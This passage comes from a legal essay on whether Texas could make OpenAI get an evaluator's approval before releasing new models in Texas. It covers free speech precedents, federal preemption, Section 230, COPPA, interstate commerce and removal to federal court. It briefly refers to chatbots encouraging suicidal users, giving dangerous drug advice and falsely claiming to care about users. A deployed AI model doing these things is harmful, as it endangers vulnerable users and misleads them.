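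Advocates have divided in much the same way. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that *Garcia* broke with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also criticised the ruling. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech, partly because the government would otherwise decide which answers AI may give. CHILD USA, a child protection group, sees in *Garcia* an emerging view that focuses on how a company designs, tests and markets a chatbot rather than on what the chatbot said. That describes the mother's claims well, but Conway did not go so far.

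*When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, recounts that the mother's lawyers also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983). In that case, a couple who exhibited a talking cat for money objected to buying a business licence, and a federal appeals court remarked that the cat had no right to free speech. The case supports the idea that producing words does not make something a speaker with rights. It does little to support the approval requirement, though, because Augusta wanted a licence fee and did not seek to check what the cat would say.

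Texas will find the rights of users harder to overcome. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments sending it. A Texan who asks ChatGPT to explain a tax bill is similarly seeking information, whether or not software can be a speaker. In defending the SCOPE Act, Texas has also told the Fifth Circuit that online services are "expressive products". A Texas judge would probably accept that most ordinary answers are protected.

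### Whether releasing a model is speech

OpenAI could argue that releasing a model is itself expression, and some older software cases support that argument. In the 1990s, export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a federal licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, in part because it set officials no firm deadlines. But the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding anywhere. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

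In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A model's weights are closer to that program than to Bernstein's code, because people don't generally read them for their ideas.

OpenAI may not need this argument. A printing press expresses nothing either, but a state would plainly be restraining a newspaper if it barred the paper from using a new press until an inspector had read sample pages. An inspector who checked only the wiring would not raise the same problem. The free speech objection therefore depends largely on what the evaluator examines.

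### Texas's order against films nobody had identified

The closest precedent is also from Texas. In 1973 the King Arts Theatre, an adults-only cinema, learned that it would lose its lease because a county attorney planned to ask a court to treat it as a public nuisance. A Texas statute let courts do this to places that habitually showed obscene films. The federal courts read the statute as allowing a judge who found that a cinema had shown obscene films to restrict its future films, including ones that no court had yet found obscene.

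The U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down in *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co.* (1980). Obscene films have no constitutional protection, but the Court was concerned about lawful ones. A cinema owner prosecuted for showing a film can defend himself by proving that it is not obscene. Under a temporary injunction, he would presumably have to obey until a court reviewed the order, and could be held in contempt for showing a film that turned out to be lawful. Texas argued that a judge would make the decision, not a censor. The Court answered that a mistaken restraint is just as unconstitutional when a judge imposes it.

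Texas wants to use the failures of OpenAI's past models to hold back models that nobody has tested. Its request is broader than the statute in *Vance*, which was aimed at obscene films, because the approval requirement would hold back every new model, including one that never gave a harmful answer. If OpenAI released a model without approval, it could not avoid contempt by proving afterwards that the model was safe.

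Justice Byron White, joined by William Rehnquist, dissented in *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co.*, arguing that the statute intruded on free speech no more than a valid criminal law against showing obscene films. That would be a good reply for Texas if it wanted an order forbidding only unlawful answers, but it doesn't justify an order that forbids both lawful and unlawful answers until an evaluator is satisfied.

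Texas could also argue that the older models would stay available, so a Texan could still ask one to explain photosynthesis. This lessens the injury, and it is a difference from films, which each have their own content. But a state could hardly block a new edition of an encyclopaedia because readers still had the old one.

*Vance* does not forbid every prior restraint. The Court stressed that the Texas procedure lacked safeguards, which leaves room for a better one.

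### Future speech under the Texas Constitution

The Texas Constitution has its own free speech clause, which lets people speak on any subject while "being responsible for the abuse of that privilege". Texas courts have long read this as favouring punishing abusive speech over preventing it. The leading modern case is *Kinney v. Barnes*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 2014.

Robert Kinney, a legal recruiter, left his firm and started a competitor. The firm's president later posted online that Kinney had once devised a kickback scheme. Kinney sued for defamation, asking only for a permanent injunction, not money. The court assumed that the statements were defamatory and held that a judge could order the president to take them down, because that would not restrain future speech. It also held that a judge could not forbid him from repeating them or saying something similar, even after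 a full trial.

The court reasoned that a speaker could get around an order covering only the exact words by rephrasing them, while an order covering similar statements would have no clear limit. Someone ordered not to say that John Smith sells handguns to minors, for example, might not know whether he could say "shotguns" instead. A false statement can also become true later. The court rejected the suggestion that the speaker could then ask the judge to change the order, holding that people should not need a court's permission to speak truthfully.

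OpenAI would rely heavily on that last point, because the approval requirement would make the company ask permission before anyone had shown that a new model's answers were false or harmful. *Kinney* also undercuts two arguments Texas might make. The court refused to let a prior restraint depend on how much money the speaker has, which weakens any argument that OpenAI is too rich for penalties to deter it. The court was also not persuaded by the argument that the internet had made harmful speech spread faster, so Texas would need to show more than that AI is new.

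Texas's best answer is that *Kinney* was about reputation, not suicide. The *Kinney* court noted that a judge may restrain speech when doing so is essential to avoid an impending danger and no less restrictive means would work. It left open whether an injunction could stop speech that threatens danger. In the O'Rourke case, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals required similar findings, backed by evidence. Texas might meet that test for a known fault in a particular model, such as a tendency to encourage users who say they want to die, but it would struggle to do so for models that do not exist yet.

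### Exceptions Texas could claim

An order against OpenAI's false advertisements falls within the exception for misleading commercial speech. In *Kinney*, the Texas Supreme Court distinguished cases about such speech from the one before it, citing a 1973 US Supreme Court decision that let a city stop a newspaper from running job advertisements for men only or women only. But the approval requirement would hold back the model's answers, most of which aren't advertisements. Charging for ChatGPT doesn't make its answers commercial speech, just as charging for a novel doesn't make it an advertisement.

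Some answers mislead customers about the product, such as when a chatbot claims to care about them, but that doesn't justify holding back everything else a model can write.

Some of the design features Texas complains about have little expressive content. For example, an alert that never reaches a parent is a broken feature, and requiring OpenAI to make it work would place almost no limit on what ChatGPT may say. *Garcia* is most useful to Texas for features like this.

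The exception gets weaker the more the "design" consists of the words themselves. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In one such case from Texas, *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), the Fifth Circuit threw out damages over an article about a dangerous sexual practice that a 14-year-old boy had apparently tried before he died. A court might well allow damages against OpenAI, because ChatGPT responds to an individual user, whereas a magazine prints the same article for everyone. But letting a state require approval before release would go much further than allowing damages after a death.

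**Rules unrelated to content.** A city may require a permit for a large gathering in a park because it has to manage crowds whatever the speakers say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that such a permit system needs clear standards and effective court review, but not all the safeguards required for film censorship. A check on a model's computer security might be treated the same way. An evaluator who refuses approval because of a model's answers about self-harm is judging content, even if the state's motive is safety.

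### Three versions of the order

Whether an exception applies depends on what the evaluator checks, which Texas describes in its request only as "guardrails". Three hypothetical versions of the requirement illustrate this. In each, OpenAI may not release a model to Texans until the evaluator approves it.

| The evaluator checks | It has to decide | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias | Which answers are balanced | Almost none |
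| Instructions for suicide | Which answers could help someone die | Arguable if narrowly written |
| Advertised safety features | Whether each feature does what OpenAI says | Best of the three |

The wording quoted from the petition does not clearly rule out a review for political bias, though press accounts do not suggest that Texas wants one. To test a model's answers on abortion or gun control, the evaluator would need an official view of what counts as balanced. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case partly about a Texas law on social media, the US Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. If chatbot output counts as speech, a review for political bias would fail a First Amendment challenge, however quickly or carefully the evaluator worked.

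The check for suicide instructions also depends on content, but it covers a narrow subject and serves an interest of the highest importance. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) involved a man who sought out suicidal people online and advised them on methods. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could not punish merely advising or encouraging suicide, but could punish assisting it, which includes giving a particular person instructions. An evaluator could draw a similar line by testing only whether the model gives methods to a user who has said they intend to die.

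Even then, the order would reach much more speech than the evaluator tested. If the evaluator refused to approve a model because of its answers to the roughly 0.15% of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the other 99.85% would lose it too, including its answers on unrelated subjects such as history or tax. OpenAI would say that a filter for the dangerous conversations is less restrictive, and Texas would have to prove that filters do not work. The evaluator also couldn't review all of the speech in advance, as a film censor could, because a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. It would have to predict them from a sample.

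The check on advertised features is the easiest to defend because the evaluator would hold OpenAI to its own advertising, without needing an opinion about what ChatGPT should say. If OpenAI advertises parental alerts, the evaluator would link an account, write messages that should trigger an alert and see whether one arrives. This check also fits the DTPA's focus on deception.

Under this version, the evaluator would still have to read the model's answers to test some advertised features, because those features are themselves limits on content. One example is the promise that the teen mode avoids romantic language. This is less worrying when OpenAI chose the limit and can drop the claim. The larger problem is that this version still holds back a whole model. An order modelled on Texas's settlement with Pieces would hold back only unsubstantiated claims about the model. It would probably survive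 a free speech challenge because it would restrain only commercial speech.

### What deadlines, written standards and court review would add

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the safeguards that a film censorship system needs. Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but Freedman still won because the system gave the censors too much power to delay films.

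The Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court, and any restraint before the court's final decision must be as brief as possible. The court must also decide promptly. In Maryland, one distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six to win on appeal. The state's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case, so the delays had kept lawful films off the screen.

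Texas's request, as reported, has none of these safeguards. An eight-week (56-day) review would be a problem even with a deadline. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that gave censors 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court.

A judge could write a faster procedure. The example below is invented, though its last step borrows from a New York law on obscene books that *Freedman* cited as a model. That law required judges to rule within two days of the hearing.

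| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | OpenAI submits a finished model |
| 14 | The evaluator approves it, or Texas asks the judge to block it |
| 17 | The judge holds a hearing, and Texas has to prove its case |
| 19 | The judge rules; without a ruling, OpenAI may release the model |

If OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Texans would have had a decision by 22 September, rather than 29 October under the eight-week review in the earlier example. The deadline would limit the harm from a mistake. A written standard would stop the evaluator from refusing a model for an unstated reason and give the judge a basis for reviewing the decision. Court review would put the burden back on Texas and largely answer the objection that a private evaluator has the last word.

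These safeguards would not make an unlawful test lawful, and they suit a model less well than a film. Under *Freedman*, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected, which a court can decide when the film is finished. Texas could never prove that everything a model might write is unprotected. It would have to persuade the judge to accept proof of a specific danger instead, and the Texas Constitution would still allow the order only if no milder one could prevent that danger.

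Short deadlines also make some tests much less useful. In two weeks, an evaluator can check whether an alert reaches a parent's phone, but not how a model behaves over months of conversation. A judge could not easily allow more time without recreating the delay that the Supreme Court rejected in the Chicago case.

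## Federal law and the effect of a Texas order outside Texas

A review procedure that met every free speech requirement could still fail if it conflicted with federal law. Valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, a rule known as preemption. Preemption applies to state court orders as well as statutes, so OpenAI could raise it against any remedy Texas seeks.

Congress can state in a statute that it preempts, or displaces, state law. If it hasn't, a court asks whether Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law, whether a company could obey both the federal and state rules, and whether the state rule would defeat the purpose of the federal one. Courts are more reluctant to find preemption in fields that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection.

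### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

As of early December 2026, no general federal statute appears to govern the safety of AI models. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. That act does not cover a chatbot that gives bad advice about drugs. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set comprehensive rules for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

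Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two drafts from 2026 would matter most to Texas.

One draft House bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would temporarily override state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

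OpenAI would argue that the relevant "law" is the injunction, because the approval requirement applies only to AI, while the DTPA doesn't target AI. Texas could cite *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state boat-safety laws and regulations did not stop injured people from suing under the common law. Texas would also argue that it wants to control the release of models, not their development. That distinction is weak, since a company develops a model in order to release it, but it might be enough. The draft would hardly affect the bar on minors, which concerns who may use a finished product.

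The second draft is a bigger threat to the approval requirement because the federal government would do the job Texas wants its evaluator to do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

If federal officials looked at a model and chose not to block it, but the Texas evaluator then refused it, Texas would cite *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from arguing under state law that the warning was inadequate. But Congress had not expressly overridden state law on prescription drug labels. If Congress did so for AI models, *Wyeth* would be little help to Texas.

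Either draft would have to be reintroduced to become law after the current Congress ends in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. A later statute could still undo a Texas injunction, because OpenAI could ask the judge to lift an order that federal law no longer allowed.

### Section 230 and text that ChatGPT writes

Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, but it protects an online service only for information that someone else provided. Under the statute, a provider of information is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A company that helps create text therefore loses the protection for that text, even if a user also contributed.

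When ChatGPT tells a teenager that two drugs are safe together, nobody outside OpenAI wrote that sentence. OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. I don't expect that argument to work, since a newspaper columnist also learned from other people's writing and answers readers' questions, but is still the author of the column. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that AI-generated text falls outside Section 230, though the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute. No appeals court seems to have settled the question for chatbots.

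OpenAI has a better claim to protection when ChatGPT quotes a website word for word, or when one person in a group chat sends another a harmful message. Its claim is weaker when ChatGPT summarises the website and adds a dangerous error, because the chatbot created the error.

Section 230's effect on age checks is less clear. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a man assaulted a girl who had joined the social network at 13 by claiming to be 18. The Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her family's claim that MySpace should have had better safeguards, including age verification. The Texas Supreme Court barred negligence claims on similar grounds in *In re Facebook* (2021), but let victims of sex traffickers pursue a claim under a state trafficking law. In both cases the danger came from another user's messages. Texas's main complaint is about messages from ChatGPT, so these rulings help OpenAI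 only with features such as group chats. Section 230 does not protect the company's own advertising.

### The federal children's privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. It also bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with how COPPA treats the same activity. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that states may still impose liability for conduct that COPPA forbids.

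Texas's bar on minors would go further than COPPA's consent rule, because it would exclude a ten-year-old even if a parent had consented. OpenAI could argue that Congress left this decision to parents. Texas would reply that COPPA regulates data and gives no child a right to an account. The dispute matters little in practice, since OpenAI's terms already exclude children under 13. COPPA's consent rule does not cover anyone aged 13 to 17, and a judge is unlikely to conclude that this omission gives a 15-year-old a federal right to use ChatGPT.

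Age verification could conflict with COPPA, because OpenAI might have to collect a nine-year-old's selfie without a parent's consent to find out that the user is nine. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said it would not bring COPPA cases against companies that collect data solely to check age, provided they meet certain conditions. That policy largely removes the conflict while it lasts.

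### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, the order also directs officials to identify state laws that make models alter truthful answers, and to withhold some federal money, including broadband grants, from states that don't comply. AGORA classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than private companies.

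An executive order does not displace state law by itself. The Constitution gives that force to federal statutes, treaties and its own provisions. A president can direct federal officials, but needs authority from one of those sources to direct a state court. Texas won the leading modern case on this, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners, and the US Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey. A federal agency's rules can displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make them, but no agency obviously has the power to decide when chatbots may go on sale.

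The task force therefore has to persuade a judge, like any other litigant. It can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with a federal statute, and OpenAI can make both arguments itself.

Trump's order also probably does not apply to this lawsuit. He aimed it at state AI laws, and the DTPA is a 1973 statute that applies equally to products such as used cars. An injunction against false advertising would not make the DTPA an AI law. The administration could more plausibly call the approval requirement an AI regulation that Texas had never enacted.

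The order asks officials to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that this proposed framework would not displace state laws on child safety. Because that exception is only part of the request for legislation, it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. It also wouldn't cover most of the approval requirement, which protects adults too.

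So far the order seems to have led to more pressure on states than court rulings. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In July the administration published a proposal against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the department filed a statement supporting Musk's company xAI in its challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make nude images of people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The department is evidently willing to oppose a state AI law even when the law is meant to prevent sexual abuse.

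There are no known reports that the Justice Department has taken a side in Texas's case. It announced another AI task force in November, but that one coordinates enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

Trump also signed an order in June 2026 that set up a federal review of advanced models before release. Urwin (2026), in *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, describes the review as voluntary. A company can take part in it and still obey a Texas judge, so the federal review does not conflict with a Texas order. OpenAI might argue that the federal review makes a second one unnecessary, but that is not a preemption argument.

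### Holding a model back from one state

Texas's request covers only Texas users, much as the Florida Attorney General seeks to stop practices "in the State of Florida". OpenAI could probably comply without delaying a model anywhere else. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the Italian privacy regulator intervened, and Meta switched off some camera effects in Texas and Illinois in 2022 because of those states' biometric laws. OpenAI would also have little reason to delay a model everywhere, since the seven million Texans assumed in earlier examples would be less than 1% of the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025.

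OpenAI would have to decide who counts as a Texas user. It can usually see a user's IP address, which gives a rough location, and it may have a billing address or permission to read a phone's location. These sources can give different locations for the same user.

| Person | What OpenAI might see | A Texas user? |
|---|---|---|
| A Houston resident using a VPN, which hides the user's location | An Ohio internet address and a Texas billing address | Almost certainly |
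| An Arizona resident changing planes in Dallas | A Texas internet address and an Arizona billing address | Unclear |
| A Texan on holiday in Colorado | A Colorado internet address and a Texas billing address | Unclear |
| Someone in Paris whose question runs on a server in Abilene, Texas | A French internet address | No |

Small error rates would affect many people. Suppose OpenAI has seven million users in Texas and 70 million in the other states. If its software fails to identify 5% of the Texans and wrongly places 0.5% of the others in Texas, 350,000 Texans get the unapproved model and 350,000 people elsewhere lose access to it. A judge should define a Texas user by facts OpenAI can check, such as the billing address if there is one and the internet address if not. Before treating the 350,000 cases in which Texans got the model as violations, the judge would have to consider under section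 17.47 whether OpenAI had reasonable procedures.

Businesses would have more trouble if a new model were available outside Texas but not in it. A company with hospitals in Dallas and Tulsa would have to run two models or keep the old one everywhere. A developer in Austin could not build on the new model, even if a competitor in Denver was already selling products built on it. If the new model were better at finding software flaws, a Texas utility would have to defend itself with the old one while attackers elsewhere used the new one.

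The reported request would stop OpenAI from releasing a new model in Texas but would not make it keep an old one running. OpenAI retires old models, and if it retired one while the replacement was still under review, an app in Austin built on the old model could stop working. A sensible order would address this, perhaps by requiring notice before a retirement, but forcing a company to keep a product on sale has little to do with preventing deception.

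### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.

OpenAI could allege that the order discriminates against other states' commerce, because it would bind a California company while Grok, which belongs to Texas-based SpaceX, stayed free of review. But the DTPA applies to everyone, and Texas used it against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. Suing one firm first is not usually this kind of discrimination.

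The main case on state laws that burden interstate commerce is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were confined in small stalls. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban and refused to treat a state law as invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere.

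The justices divided over a second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Six justices kept the test available for laws that don't discriminate. Five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The farmers lost because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought a court could not weigh their costs against California's moral interest in how pigs are treated.

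OpenAI would argue that Texas would impose a heavier burden than California imposed on pork producers. A pork producer can label one shipment for California, but software serves customers in many states at once, and mistakes about users' locations would deprive people in Oklahoma of a model that Oklahoma allows. The local benefit is also uncertain, since a review can delay a safer model.

Texas can answer that it is asking for less than California got. California's rule changed how farmers in Iowa kept their animals, whereas Texas would leave OpenAI free to build any model and sell it in the other 49 states. Texas could also cite *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021), about a Kentucky law against price gouging. Sellers on Amazon complained that the law controlled their prices nationwide because Amazon did not let them set a separate price for Kentucky. The Sixth Circuit thought the challenge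 would probably fail, because the effect outside Kentucky came from Amazon's own choices. If OpenAI delayed a model everywhere to avoid sorting its users by state, Texas would argue that the delay elsewhere was likewise OpenAI's choice.

Texas probably has the stronger argument here, except on downloadable models, which OpenAI can't keep out of Texas while releasing them elsewhere. An order covering those models would in effect let a Texas evaluator decide whether OpenAI could publish them anywhere. A judge could avoid this problem by excluding them from the order, but Texans could then run models that nobody had reviewed.

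### When two states' evaluators disagree

If an Arizona court also required approval of new models, its evaluator might accept a model that the Texas evaluator rejected. OpenAI could obey both courts by releasing the model in Arizona and withholding it in Texas. The two orders would not conflict, because Arizona's approval would permit a release without requiring one in Texas.

States must generally respect each other's court judgments, but that rule would not require Texas to allow the model. Texas would not have been a party to the Arizona case, and in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) the US Supreme Court held that one state's injunction could not control a case in another state between different parties. OpenAI could still show the Texas judge the Arizona results. If both evaluators had run the same tests and one had simply set a higher pass mark, the judge would have to decide whether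 the DTPA supported the higher mark. If the Texas evaluator had found that the model encouraged suicide in long conversations, and Arizona had tested only short ones, the Arizona approval should count for very little.

The conflict would be more serious if the courts issued contradictory orders. An Arizona court might require OpenAI to alert parents whenever a teenager mentions self-harm, while a Texas court required the teenager's agreement first. OpenAI could comply with both by using different settings in each state. Complying would be much harder if the courts required different behaviour to be trained into the model, because OpenAI would have to train and test separate versions. A court would then have better grounds to find an excessive burden on commerce than if the orders differed only over approval.

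More evaluators would also mean more mistaken refusals. If ten states each had an evaluator with an independent 10% chance of refusing a safe model, all ten would approve it only about 35% of the time. Real evaluators would probably share methods and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, this risk is the best practical argument for a single federal reviewer.

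### Why the case will probably stay in a Texas court

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the federal court could have heard it originally. The usual grounds don't apply to a state's lawsuit under its own law. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state. They can also hear claims under federal law, but the two Texas counts rest on state statutes. A defence based on federal law doesn't make a case removable, so if OpenAI argued that Section 230 blocked every order Texas requested, the Collin County judge would normally rule on that argument.

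OpenAI has already tried to move Florida's lawsuit to federal court. As part of its consumer protection claim, Florida had alleged that ChatGPT collected data from children in ways that violate COPPA. OpenAI argued that this allegation raised a federal question, and the case went to Judge Aileen Cannon. Florida replied that it was not suing under COPPA and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

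Cannon's court sent Florida's case back to state court in September. It held that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It also rejected complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal statute covers a field so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. Press accounts of the Texas petition don't mention COPPA, so OpenAI would have even weaker grounds for moving that case to federal court.

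Texas has good reason not to add a claim under COPPA itself, because OpenAI could then remove the case to federal court. Texas might also have to sue elsewhere. A federal judge ruled in Florida's case against Meta that COPPA claims generally belong where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*.

OpenAI's other possible route to federal court is a statute that protects federal officers and people acting under them. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026), the defendant must have acted under a federal officer, the suit must relate to that work, and the defendant must have a plausible federal defence. Chevron had refined aviation fuel for the military in the Second World War, and a Louisiana parish was suing over how it produced crude oil at the time. The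 Court held that the crude oil production was closely enough related to the refining, even though Chevron's contract did not say how to obtain the oil, but added that a "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" connection would not be enough.

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, used this statute after Florida sued it over children's accounts. Its argument relied on the advertisements it runs for federal agencies, as Bolado (2026) explains in *Fla. Asks 11th Circ. To Send Snap Suit Back To State Court*. A federal judge kept the case in federal court and refused to order Snap to keep children off the app, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). Florida appealed the decision to keep the case there.

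OpenAI sells ChatGPT to federal agencies and lets the government test its models, but neither activity is closely related to whether it misled Texan parents. Voluntary testing is also a weak basis for removal to federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007) that a company does not act under a federal officer just by complying with federal regulation. OpenAI has a slightly better argument for removal based on the approval requirement, which could prevent an army base in Texas from using a new model. A judge could resolve most of that problem by exempting federal agencies.

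OpenAI could still dispute the court's power over it if the case stayed in state court. Paxton has also sued Netflix in Collin County over deceptive practices, and Netflix argued that a court there could not judge decisions its executives made 1,700 miles away, according to Next TMT, a media newsletter. OpenAI could make the same argument about its engineers in San Francisco, but it sells what they build to Texans.

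xAI asked a federal judge to block Minnesota's law, but OpenAI could not easily use that route to halt the Texas case. Under a doctrine from *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal courts generally won't interfere with a state's enforcement case that is already under way if the defendant can raise its federal objections there. OpenAI would have to take those objections through the Texas courts, and could then ask the US Supreme Court to review them.
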